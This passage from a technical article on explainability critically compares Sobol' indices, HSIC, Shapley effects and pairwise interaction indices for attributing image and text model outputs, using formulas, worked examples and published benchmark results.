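The method starts with the 11-by-11 grid of patches, so $d = 121$. A mask gives each patch a value $m$, and each pixel in the patch becomes $m$ times its original value plus $1-m$ times the baseline. The masks come from a Sobol' sequence, whose points cover the space of possible masks more evenly than random points would. Tables $A$ and $B$ each hold $N = 32$ masks, with one row per mask and one column per patch.

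For each patch $i$, a third table $C^{(i)}$ is a copy of $A$ with column $i$ replaced by column $i$ of $B$. Row $j$ of $C^{(i)}$ therefore differs from row $j$ of $A$ only in patch $i$, and shares only patch $i$ with row $j$ of $B$. Running the model on every masked image in $A$, $B$ and the 121 tables $C^{(i)}$ takes $N(d+2) = 32 \times 123 = 3{,}936$ forward passes.

The indices then follow from two formulas by the statistician Michiel Jansen, where $\hat V$ is the variance of the outputs on $A$:

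$$\hat S_{Ti} = \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_j \bigl(f(A_j)-f(C^{(i)}_j)\bigr)^2}{\hat V}, \qquad \hat S_i = \frac{\hat V-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_j \bigl(f(B_j)-f(C^{(i)}_j)\bigr)^2}{\hat V}.$$

The first formula compares masks that differ only in patch $i$, which is the redrawing rule for the total-order index. The second compares masks that have only patch $i$ in common. If patch $i$ determined the output by itself, the two outputs in each pair would be equal, the sum would be zero and the index would be 1. If patch $i$ had no main effect, half the mean squared difference would be close to the full variance and the index would be close to 0. The last step smoothly enlarges the 11-by-11 grid of scores to the size of the image.

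The same forward passes produce both maps, so a user can compare them patch by patch to see where interactions matter. Fel and colleagues interpret their lynx picture as showing that the ear tufts depend on an eye, but the maps can't confirm this. The gap between the indices shows only that the tufts interact with some other region, which could equally be the other ear or the fur.

### Results on the deletion test

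Fel and colleagues ranked pixels by several methods and compared the rankings by their deletion scores. To compute this score, they replaced pixels with a grey baseline, starting with the highest-ranked, and averaged the class score along the way. A good ranking should make the class score drop sharply early on. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks from 2014 to 2019.

| Ranking | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
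|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-order index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| First-order index | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
| Random removal | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

RISE (2018) is a black-box method that averages random masks, weighting each by the class score the model gives the masked image. Integrated Gradients (2017) adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the image, so it needs access to the model's internals. Total-order indices had the lowest deletion score of the black-box methods on every network, using about half as many forward passes as RISE. The networks are old and the scores themselves are out of date, but the gap between the first two rows still matters because Fel and colleagues take it as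 evidence that explanations must include interactions.

They also cite the poor scores of occlusion, which they call a first-order method. This argument fails because the drop in the model's output when a region is occluded includes all of that region's interactions. Occlusion also did far worse than random removal, and leaving out interactions would not alone make a ranking worse than chance.

### Interactions or noise?

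Sampling noise could also contribute to the gap between total-order and first-order indices, though this is an inference from the formulas, not a claim by Fel and colleagues. With 121 patches, the first-order indices average at most 1/121, or 0.008, so for a typical patch the first-order formula subtracts at least 99% of the variance from the total variance. A small error in either quantity can then be larger than the difference between them.

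An error in $\hat V$ doesn't change the ranking, because all patches share the same $\hat V$. Much of the error in the second quantity is also common to all patches, because the tables $C^{(i)}$ are near copies of one another. But the remaining error is large. In an additive model with 121 equally important patches and masks drawn independently at random, the error specific to each patch has a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt{S_i/N}$. For $N = 32$ this is 0.032, or four times the index itself. Under the same conditions, the total-order estimate is off by only about a fifth of its value. The two indices are equal in this model, so the first-order ranking would do worse on the deletion test than the total-order ranking even though the model has no interactions.

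Owen (2016), in *Sobol’ Indices*, gives a more general reason for the difference. The total-order index has an estimator that is an average of squares, so the estimate is exactly zero for any region that never affects the output. He shows that no such estimator exists for the first-order index of a single region, so a patch that does nothing can get a higher first-order estimate than one that matters. A better estimator was also available in Owen (2012), *Better estimation of small Sobol’ sensitivity indices*, which uses three independent input vectors instead of two and is much more accurate when the index is small.

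The published results fit this explanation in two ways. On EfficientNet and MobileNetV2, the first-order ranking did worse than random removal, although true main effects should carry some information about what matters. This is weak evidence, because random removal scatters the missing pixels across the image, which may do more damage than removing whole patches. Fel and colleagues also reduced $N$ for the total-order index on ResNet50V2. The deletion score was 0.151 with $N = 4$ and 0.123 with $N = 16$, and it levelled off at about 0.12 from $N = 20$. Noise alone can therefore shift the score by 0.03, compared with a gap of 0.049 between the two indices on that network.

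They did not vary $N$ for the first-order index, which would distinguish between the two explanations. That test would take a lot of computation with Jansen's formula. Cutting the error in the additive example to a quarter of the index would require an $N$ of about 7,700, or nearly a million forward passes per image.

### What a deletion score can show

Even without noise, deletion scores would be a poor test of the argument for total-order indices. In the ten-region conjunction, removing any one of the ten regions takes the output to 0. A ranking that puts all ten first therefore scores almost the same as one that puts one of them first and the other nine last. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first would be a stricter test, because ranking even one of the ten regions too low would make the output drop to 0 early. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) uses this reverse order, aiming to capture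 redundant information better.

A second weakness is that removing pixels creates images unlike any in the training data. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the baselines that remove information most effectively also push images furthest from that data. Deletion scores therefore depend on the choice of baseline. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes such measures as too fragile to rank attribution methods reliably.

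The insertion test reverses the procedure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the original version, which starts from a blurred image, restores pixels from the highest-ranked down and averages the class score along the way. A higher average is better. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) reports both deletion and insertion scores on 1,000 ImageNet images. On ResNet50, total-order indices, which include interactions, beat KernelSHAP's additive scores on deletion (0.121 against 0.185) but lose to them on insertion (0.370 against 0.480). The same reversal occurs on the other three networks.

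The reversal has several possible explanations, but none shows which test is more reliable. Novello and colleagues suggest that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. Fel and colleagues preferred deletion because the first few pixels restored affect the insertion score disproportionately. *Back to the Baseline* adds that insertion favours methods that make the image resemble the training images again in as few steps as possible.

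A bad explanation can also do well on such tests. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately incorrect map that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics. The deletion results therefore show that total-order indices give a good order for deleting pixels, but not that they explain the model better.

### Text, where occlusion did better

Fel and colleagues also tested two older types of language model, a fine-tuned BERT and a bidirectional LSTM, both trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They ranked the words in 1,000 sentences, removed up to 20 words from each and measured the effect on classification, with a lower score again being better.

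| Ranking | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.531 | 0.440 |
| Total-order index with a sign | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Total-order index | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Best gradient-based method | 0.682 | 0.529 |

Both total-order scores beat the gradient-based methods, but occlusion, the worst method on images, did best. Fel and colleagues blame the mask distribution, which removes about half the words and often takes out the ones that the classification depends on. When they lowered the threshold so that the masks removed about 5% of the words, the score for BERT improved to 0.527, about the same as occlusion's.

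That result supports their explanation but weakens the case for the index. The total-order index averages the squared effect of a word over the masks of all the other words. If the other words are nearly always visible, it approaches the squared drop under occlusion, times a constant shared by all words. With the sign added, the two methods then rank the words the same way. The index's match with occlusion under these masks is roughly what we would expect if it had nearly become occlusion, but it needs many more forward passes. Fel and colleagues believe the index could do well on language tasks more complex than sentiment classification, but they did not test any.

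### Sign and partners

The total-order index measures how much a region matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the output. In the model $x_1 - x_2$, both regions have an index of 1/2, although one raises the output and the other lowers it. A bright patch on a heatmap for "cat" may therefore be a dog that makes the model less confident. The index also doesn't distinguish AND from OR, because each region has an index of 2/3 in both.

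To restore the direction, Fel and colleagues propose a signed variant:

$$\hat S^{\Delta}_{Ti} = \hat S_{Ti} \times \mathrm{sign}\bigl(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})\bigr),$$

where $f(x)$ is the output on the intact image and $f(x_{\setminus i})$ is the output with only region $i$ masked. This adds 122 forward passes for an 11-by-11 grid.

Fel and colleagues tested the signed variant on the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a human-drawn box around the object. They used images from VOC and COCO, two collections whose photographs often contain several kinds of object. Adding the sign improved accuracy in three of four comparisons, for example from 87.7% to 89.8% for VGG16 on VOC, but reduced it from 89.6% to 86.7% for ResNet50 on the same images. On ImageNet, where photographs usually show one main object, adding the sign made the deletion score worse on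 all four networks. On EfficientNet the score rose from 0.104 to 0.147, which is worse than random removal. They recommend the signed variant only for images with several labels.

The sign comes from occlusion, which can miss a region's importance when another region can substitute for it. Under AND, masking one region lowers the output, so both regions get +2/3. Under OR, masking one region changes nothing, so the sign is 0 and the signed index is also 0. In a real network, the change would rarely be exactly zero, so a patch with a good substitute elsewhere would get its sign from a tiny fluctuation. This may partly explain the worse deletion scores, since a patch that gets a minus sign by accident drops to the bottom of the ranking.

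The index also doesn't show which patches interact with each other. In a photograph with two separate AND pairs, all four patches would have the same total-order index, however they were paired. Sobol' also defined indices for sets of inputs, so one can calculate the share of each pair, but the 11-by-11 grid has 7,260 pairs to choose from. The problem is easier with fewer factors. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) calculates Sobol indices for the units inside image networks, using image augmentations, both single and combined, as the factors instead of patches.

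### Shapley effects

Total-order indices sum to 1.62 for the kettle sentence and to about 5 for the ten-region conjunction, so a region's score of 0.5 is not a 50% share of the output's variance. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) calls this a normalization issue and points to Shapley effects as the remedy.

Owen derived them in 2014 by applying Shapley's rule to variance. The players are again the inputs, but the payoff to a set of players is now the variance that those inputs explain, $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_u])$. In his slides of 2016, he gives the result for independent inputs, which in the notation used here is

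$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \sum_{u \ni i} \frac{1}{|u|}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_u)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

A region's Shapley effect is its main effect plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in. The first-order index excludes these interactions and the total-order index includes them in full, so $S_i \le \mathrm{Sh}_i \le S_{Ti}$. The Shapley effects of all regions always sum to 1. In the kettle sentence, the effect is 0.68 for "never" and 0.32 for "fails". In the ten-region conjunction, each region's effect is 0.1, between its first-order index of 0.001 and its total-order index of 0.5.

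Shapley effects are easy to confuse with the Shapley values that SHAP reports. Both use the same rule, but SHAP divides up the output itself rather than its variance, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Under XOR, each region has a Shapley value of 0 and a Shapley effect of 1/2.

But each region also has a Shapley effect of 1/2 under AND, OR and the average of two regions. Two interchangeable regions whose scores must sum to 1 can only score 1/2 each. Shapley effects therefore have the correct sum but lose information that the total-order index provides, since that index at least separates the average from AND and XOR. In *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, Rabitti and Borgonovo note that Shapley effects describe single inputs and give no information about interactions, and they extend Shapley effects to sets of inputs.

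Owen considers Shapley effects the more reasonable allocation, but the two Sobol' indices are easier to compute and provide bounds on them. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) concludes that Shapley effects are needed only if the gap between the bounds is large or the inputs are dependent. Drawing masks independently rules out dependence, but a strong interaction makes the gap large, as in the ten-region conjunction. Song, Nelson and Staum, who named Shapley effects, warn in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016) that even the two Sobol' indices together can misrepresent an input's importance when the model contains interactions. They propose a Monte Carlo approximation of Shapley effects, because the exact calculation involves every subset of the inputs.

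### HSIC attribution

The follow-up by Novello, Fel and colleagues is directly relevant to the question of noise. It replaces variance with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures the statistical dependence between a patch's mask and the model's output. The masks are binary, and each patch of a 7-by-7 grid stays visible half the time. In effect, the method measures how far the distribution of outputs with patch $i$ visible is from the distribution with patch $i$ masked. Every mask contributes to the score of every patch, so 1,536 forward passes are enough for the more accurate of the method's two versions.

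HSIC mostly scores patches acting alone. If the output can only be 0 or 1, its distribution depends only on its mean, so HSIC ranks patches exactly as first-order indices do. If the output is the XOR of two regions, both score zero. Novello and colleagues give a similar example, in which one variable affects the output directly and two others affect it only in combination. HSIC was about 0.018 for the first variable and below 0.00001 for each of the others.

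Despite this, HSIC beat total-order indices on the deletion test.

| Ranking | ResNet50 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, one patch at a time | 0.105 | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| Total-order index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |

HSIC also did better on insertion for all four networks. Novello and colleagues note in a footnote that a "total" version of HSIC, which includes interactions, brought no significant advantage. If total-order indices beat first-order ones because of interactions, HSIC should have done worse, since it misses some of them, and adding them should have helped. The results fit the noise explanation better.

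They don't settle the question, however. The total-order scores are identical to those that Fel and colleagues published for an 11-by-11 grid, so the coarser grid may have helped HSIC. And when the output can take many values, HSIC also detects changes in the output's spread, which interactions can cause. A patch that makes the output more variable without changing its mean has a first-order index of 0 but a positive HSIC.

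HSIC can also score pairs of patches, which total-order indices cannot do. For patches $i$ and $j$, one calculates the dependence between the output and the joint state of both masks, then subtracts the two separate scores:

$$\mathcal{H}_{i\times j} = \mathcal{H}_{(i,j)} - \mathcal{H}_i - \mathcal{H}_j.$$

The subtraction removes the separate effects only for certain measures of similarity between masks, and Novello and colleagues prove that a simple measure works for binary masks with equal probabilities. Scoring the 1,176 pairs on the grid takes no further forward passes. In a picture of a puma, the left and right whiskers had a joint score of 9.2, while the best single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. In the three other pictures shown, the best pair scored lower than the best single patch. Novello and colleagues chose these pictures by hand and say that not all images have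 significant interactions.

This kind of pair score doesn't measure exactly the same interaction as the second difference, because HSIC compares whole distributions of outputs, and even an additive model can make the distribution depend on two masks jointly. For example, the average of two regions has a second difference of zero, but the paper's choice of Gaussian kernel gives it a pair score of 0.022, compared with 0.054 for each region alone. Pair scores also can't be negative, so they don't distinguish synergy from redundancy. The whisker result shows that the two patches are worth examining together, but we need the model's outputs under the four masks of the pair to tell whether the whiskers reinforce or substitute for each other.

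## The case for reporting each interaction as its own term

A total-order index shows that a region interacts, but not with which other region or in which direction. For some models, this missing information is most of the explanation. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a caption fits a picture by turning each into a vector and comparing the two. In a simplified version, the caption's vector is the sum of one vector per word, the picture's vector is the sum of one vector per patch, and a masked word or patch contributes a zero vector. The score is the inner product of the two sums, which expands into one term for every pairing of a word with a patch. The score is zero if all the words or all the patches are masked, so this model consists entirely of interactions.

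Suppose two models score how well the words "dog" and "ball" match a picture with one patch for each object. The first model matches each word to the correct patch, while the second matches "dog" to the ball and "ball" to the dog. Each match adds one point, so both models give the intact input a score of 2. In both models, every word and patch has a Shapley value of 1/2, and the total-order indices are also identical. Only the terms for pairs show that the second model has confused the objects.

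The argument for reporting interactions separately is that readers need to know which regions act together, and whether they reinforce or replace each other. But there are several ways to calculate the interaction terms, and they give different results even for very simple functions.

### Möbius coefficients

The simplest terms to report are the Harsanyi dividends, also called Möbius coefficients. The coefficient of a set $S$ is the discrete derivative $\Delta_S(T)$ with $T$ empty. The output under any mask is the sum of the coefficients of the sets whose regions are all visible.

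In the kettle sentence, the coefficients are 0.5 for the empty set, −0.1 for "never", −0.4 for "fails" and +0.9 for the pair. With only "fails" visible, the output is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and with both words visible all four terms add up to 0.9.

Reporting all the coefficients would reproduce every output exactly, but $d$ regions have $2^d$ coefficients, and sometimes none of them is negligible. For example, if any one of ten patches is enough for "cat", each of the 1,023 non-empty sets of patches has a coefficient of +1 if its size is odd or −1 if it is even. Saying that any one of the ten patches is enough explains the output much better than listing those coefficients.

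Large sets also magnify errors, because a coefficient of order $k$ adds and subtracts $2^k$ outputs. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) shows that if an approximation of the value function is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on every mask, the error is at most $2\varepsilon$ for a Shapley value, $4\varepsilon$ for a pair and $2^k\varepsilon$ for an interaction of order $k$.

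In practice, therefore, explanations include interactions only up to some maximum order, usually two or three. This requires a rule for handling the coefficients of larger sets.

### Four interaction indices

An explanation of order one has terms only for single regions, and Shapley's four properties determine how to divide each coefficient among them. At order two, which adds terms for pairs, the same properties do not determine a unique division. For example, the only nonzero coefficient of $f = x_1x_2x_3$ is 1, for the set of all three regions. Symmetry makes the three single terms equal, say $s$, and the three pair terms equal, say $p$. Efficiency then requires $3s + 3p = 1$, which is one equation with two unknowns, so each index needs an additional rule.

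Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens gave up efficiency in their Shapley interaction index of 1999. They defined the term for a pair recursively: it is region 1's Shapley value when region 2 is always visible, minus its Shapley value when region 2 is always masked. With region 2 visible, $x_1x_2x_3$ becomes $x_1x_3$, and region 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2. With region 2 masked, the function is 0. The pair term is therefore 1/2. For a set $S$ of any size, the recursion leads to

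$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|S|-|T|)!}{(d-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S(T),$$

where $N$ is the set of all regions and $\Delta_S(T)$ is the discrete derivative. Single regions keep their ordinary Shapley values, here 1/3 each, and these already use up the whole output. The singles and pairs together sum to 5/2, although the output only rises by 1.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) object to this inflation in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. They show that the pair terms alone sum to $n/2$ for a product of $n$ features, so the excess depends on the size of the interaction and a reader can't correct for it. Their Shapley–Taylor index restores efficiency. It also requires that terms below the maximum order contain no part of a larger interaction. At order two, this makes $s = 0$ and $p = 1/3$. In general, the lower-order terms are plain Möbius coefficients,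 and the coefficient of each set larger than the maximum order is split equally among its subsets of maximum order.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, think Shapley–Taylor puts too much into the highest-order terms. They start from the weighted regression behind KernelSHAP and add a term for each pair. Among all indices that solve some regression of this kind, Faith-Shap is the only one with all four Shapley properties. For $x_1x_2x_3$, let $s$ be the term for each single region and $p$ the term for each pair. The fit must be exact on the intact input, so $p = 1/3 - s$. It predicts $s$ with one region visible and $2s + p = s + 1/3$ with two. The true output is 0 in both cases, and all six of these masks have equal weight. Minimising $s^2 + (s + 1/3)^2$ gives $s = -1/6$ and $p = 1/2$. The squared errors over the six masks sum to 1/6, compared with 1/3 for the Shapley–Taylor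 terms.

The single terms are negative, even though no region ever lowers the output of $x_1x_2x_3$, because they offset the pair terms. When two regions are visible, the true output is 0, but the pair term contributes 1/2, and the two single terms together subtract 1/3. A Faith-Shap term is a coefficient in an approximation, so we can't read a single term as the effect of revealing that region by itself.

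The fourth index, n-Shapley values, comes from Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg (2023). It keeps the top-order terms of the Shapley interaction index and corrects the lower orders so that the total comes out right. At order two, the single term for region $i$ is

$$\phi_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} I(\{i,j\}),$$

which for $x_1x_2x_3$ is $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, cites their result that n-Shapley values of order $n$ recover models whose interactions go no higher than that order.

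Dhamdhere and colleagues had already considered the order-two correction and criticised it because the single terms can have the wrong sign. Their example is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$, where one would expect each feature's own effect to be 1. They report $1 - c/3$, which is negative when $c$ exceeds 3, but their formula gives $1 - c/6$, which is negative only when $c$ exceeds 6. Faith-Shap also gives $1 - c/6$, so the criticism applies to it as well.

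All four indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and dummy. The table shows the other differences, with a four-region product added for comparison.

| Index (order two) | Terms sum to the total | $x_1x_2x_3$: single, pair | $x_1x_2x_3x_4$: single, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | No | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/3 |
| n-Shapley values | Yes | −1/6, 1/2 | −1/4, 1/3 |
| Shapley–Taylor | Yes | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/6 |
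| Faith-Shap | Yes | −1/6, 1/2 | −1/5, 3/10 |

### Why the pair terms differ

At order two, every pair term in the table averages the pair's second difference over different masks of the other regions. For regions 1 and 2 of $x_1x_2x_3$, the second difference is 1 when region 3 is visible and 0 when it is masked, so the pair term equals the weight that the index puts on region 3 being visible.

To compare the weights, let each region be visible independently with probability $t$. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, use the fact that the Shapley value is a region's average effect under such masks, averaged again over all $t$ from 0 to 1. Pair terms have the same form. If $D(t)$ is the average second difference when the other regions are visible with probability $t$, the pair terms are

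$$\int_0^1 D(t)\,dt, \qquad \int_0^1 2(1-t)\,D(t)\,dt, \qquad \int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,D(t)\,dt$$

for the Shapley interaction index, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap respectively. The first weights all values of $t$ equally. Shapley–Taylor favours masks that hide most of the input, and Faith-Shap favours masks that hide about half. For $x_1x_2x_3$ we have $D(t) = t$, and the integrals are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. For the four-region product, $D(t) = t^2$, and they are 1/3, 1/6 and 3/10. The first and third agree on three regions only because both weightings are symmetric around $t = 1/2$ and $D$ is a straight line.

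The choice of weights can change the sign of a term. Tsai and colleagues imagine a task for eleven people that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because people get in each other's way. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the values used to build the example. The Shapley interaction index of each pair is 0. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, since nobody achieves anything alone, and divides the total of 5.5 among the pairs, at +0.1 each. A reader would conclude that these people help each other, but they do so only when the second person arrives and makes the task possible. The terms come out positive because Shapley–Taylor gives small groups the most weight.

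Dhamdhere and colleagues give a counterexample that favours their own index, Shapley–Taylor. The majority function of three regions is 1 when at least two are visible. For any pair, the second difference is +1 with the third region masked and −1 with it visible. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap both average these to 0, while Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3. The zero is a correct average of two opposite effects, although Dhamdhere and colleagues find it unreasonable for a function that depends so heavily on interaction. The additive score of "fails" is close to zero for the same reason. An explanation that stops at pairs can therefore miss a three-way interaction, as an additive explanation can miss a pairwise one, and the remedy in both cases is to report the next order. For the majority function, the Möbius coefficients are 0 for each region, 1 for each pair and −2 for the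 triple, and together they determine the function completely.

### The Fourier expansion over masks

The Möbius expansion measures everything from the fully masked input. Another expansion treats all masks alike, and it connects signed interaction terms to the Sobol' indices. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use it as the basis of an algorithm that searches for a small number of large interactions. For each set $S$ of regions, define

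$$\chi_S(x) = (-1)^{\sum_{i \in S} x_i},$$

which is +1 when an even number of the regions in $S$ are visible and −1 when an odd number are. Every value function is a sum of these functions,

$$f(x) = \sum_S F(S)\,\chi_S(x), \qquad F(S) = \frac{1}{2^d}\sum_x f(x)\,\chi_S(x),$$

and the numbers $F(S)$ are its Fourier coefficients.

Suppose that each region stays visible half the time, independently of the others. A function $\chi_T$ then averages to zero over the state of any region in $T$. If we fix the states of the regions in $S$ and average over the rest, only the terms with $T \subseteq S$ survive. Subtracting the effects of all smaller sets leaves $F(S)\chi_S(x)$, so this is the Hoeffding effect of $S$. Its mean is zero and its square is always $F(S)^2$, which must therefore be its variance. The Sobol' index of $S$ is

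$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_S)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{F(S)^2}{\sum_{T \neq \varnothing} F(T)^2}.$$

A region's first-order index depends only on that region's own coefficient. Its total-order index is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the sets that contain it, divided by the variance. The identity holds only for this mask distribution; if regions stay visible nine times out of ten, for example, the functions $\chi_S$ are no longer uncorrelated.

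In the kettle sentence, the coefficients are −0.175 for "never", −0.025 for "fails" and 0.225 for the pair. Dividing their squares by the variance gives the shares found earlier, 37%, 1% and 62%. Multiplying each coefficient $F(S)$ by $(-2)^{|S|}$ converts it back to the units of the output. The results are 0.35 and 0.05, the average effects of the two words, and 0.9, the second difference of the pair. Game theorists call these Banzhaf interaction indices, and for a pair the index equals $D(1/2)$. Total-order indices are computed by squaring and adding the coefficients $F(S)$, which discards their signs and the information about which inputs interact with each other.

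Neither the Möbius nor the Fourier expansion is always shorter. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ has one nonzero Möbius coefficient but eight nonzero Fourier coefficients, each +1/8 or −1/8. A function that is 1 when an odd number of ten regions are visible, and 0 otherwise, has only two nonzero Fourier coefficients, but its Möbius coefficients are nonzero for all 1,023 non-empty sets, and the largest in magnitude is −512. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier expansion partly because each Fourier coefficient is an average, so small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the coefficient. They can then convert the large coefficients into any of the other indices.

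### Integrated Hessians

For smooth models, there is also a way to calculate interactions from derivatives. It starts from Integrated Gradients, with a straight path from the baseline $\tilde{x}$ to the input $x$. A feature's score is itself a function of the input, so we can apply the same method to it. Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee proposed this in 2021 under the name Integrated Hessians. For two different features, the result is

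$$a_{ij} = (x_i-\tilde{x}_i)(x_j-\tilde{x}_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(\tilde{x}+st(x-\tilde{x})\bigr)\,ds\,dt.$$

A similar formula gives a term $a_{ii}$ for each feature's interaction with itself. The terms form a table with one row and one column per feature. Each row sums to its feature's Integrated Gradients score, and the whole table sums to the difference between the output and the baseline output. In an additive model, every term for two different features is zero.

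For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, all nine entries of the table are 1/9. Each pair appears twice, as $a_{12}$ and $a_{21}$ for example, so it gets 2/9, which is another answer for the same function. Each feature also gets 1/9 for itself, although no feature has any effect alone, so the self-terms are not main effects. For $3x_1x_2$, the self-terms make up half of the total.

Butler and colleagues extended the method to higher orders in 2025, by applying the attribution three or more times. The result at order three is a cube of numbers whose slices sum to the order-two table. They trained a Gaussian process (a smooth regression model) on 500 noisy samples of

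$$3x_1x_2x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + x_5x_6 + x_6x_7x_8,$$

and found that the terms of orders two and three matched the products in the formula. They also drew the order-two terms for three house valuations in Taipei as graphs, with features as nodes and interactions as edges. Distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act jointly in all three. This is a small demonstration, on one known function and three houses. Higher orders are also harder to read. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the entries that contain all three features sum to only 2/9, and the rest of the output goes to entries such as $a_{112}$. Butler and colleagues concede that the difference between $a_{112}$ and $a_{122}$ is hard to picture, and suggest adding such entries together.

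Like Integrated Gradients, the method needs access to the model's internals. It also relies on second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in the many networks whose ReLU units make the output piecewise linear. For these networks, the formula gives zero for every pair unless one first replaces the ReLU units with smooth ones.

### Reading the sign of a term

Dhamdhere and colleagues calculated Shapley–Taylor terms for a small convolutional network on a hundred film-review sentences. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation had an interaction of 0.778, measured as a fraction of the total change in output. In a review that begins "A crisp psychological drama", the word "A" had almost no effect alone, but its interaction with "crisp" was 0.48. They think that "crisp" matters more at the start of a review, and that "A" marks the start. No list of single-word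 scores would suggest this. In a question-answering model, pair terms showed that the model had matched "percentage" in the question to "percent" in the passage. Earlier analyses could show whether such a model ignored a word in the question, but not which word in the passage the model matched it with.

The sign of a pair term is easy to misread without the single terms. A negative pair term means the two regions' effects overlap if each region raises the output, but if both lower it, overlap makes the pair term positive. Dhamdhere and colleagues saw this in a random forest predicting Boston house prices. For houses priced below the average, the influential features had negative effects, and most of the strong pairs had positive interactions. The researchers attribute the overlap to correlations between the features.

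Two different mechanisms can also produce the same pair term. Oh compares an OR whose inputs are both 1 with an AND whose first input is 1 and second input is 0. When missing features take the values 0 and 1 equally often, both pairs have the same interaction value, a second difference of −1/4. Yet the second feature makes the first unnecessary in the OR and prevents it from having any effect in the AND. In Oh's synthetic tests, a classifier that used only the interaction value never distinguished these cases. Oh's method, which gives each feature a label such as redundant, gated or amplified, identified them with an accuracy of 0.74 to 0.76.

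But this is an argument against reporting the pair term alone. The single terms already distinguish the two cases, because they are +1/4 and +1/4 for the OR, and +1/4 and −1/4 for the AND. Oh finds that the same labels work about equally well when calculated from Shapley interaction values together with the effect of the remaining features. On eight real tabular data sets, between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels, so the additional terms often contain information that the single scores don't.

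### Case studies with language and vision models

In their case studies, Kang and colleagues compare interaction terms with SHAP scores on the same inputs. The simplest case uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, so a reader might conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise. SPEX instead reports a positive interaction between the two words. Masking "never" turns the prediction from positive to negative, which supports this account.

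The second case is a trick version of the trolley problem. The trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. The model has to say whether "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. The answer is clearly "true", but GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, said "false" 92.1% of the time. Kang and colleagues masked words in the prompt and recorded the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False".

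In the SHAP map, the two occurrences of "trolley" push the model most strongly towards the wrong answer, while the last sentence seems to help. SPEX finds a negative fourth-order interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has overfitted to the original problem, in which pulling the lever saves five people. This is plausible, since the words together identify the famous puzzle but none does so alone. The SHAP map would also fit a model that reacts badly to the word "trolley" alone. To decide between these explanations, one could replace the four words with others that describe the same situation and see how often the model still gets it wrong.

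Kang and colleagues did run a check of this kind on a second model, Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct, which answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 runs. SPEX gave negative terms to many single words in the last sentence, about stretching, and found a third-order interaction among "you haven't yet". SHAP put the most negative scores on "pulling" and "lever" and positive scores on the words around them. When the researchers deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. This result agrees better with SPEX than with SHAP, but much of what it confirms is single-word terms, so it supports separating main effects from interactions more than it supports any particular interaction. The model still failed about four times out of five, so most of the error has some other source.

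In the third case, the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B described a photograph as "A dog playing with a basketball." Kang and colleagues divided the image into a 6-by-8 grid, masked patches by blurring them, and measured the log-probability of the same description. The SHAP map highlights the dog and the ball. The SPEX explanation also includes positive interactions between patches of the dog and patches of the ball, and negative interactions between different parts of the dog. The negative interactions reflect a redundancy that the SHAP map doesn't show. Several parts of the dog are each enough to recognise it, so additional parts contribute less.

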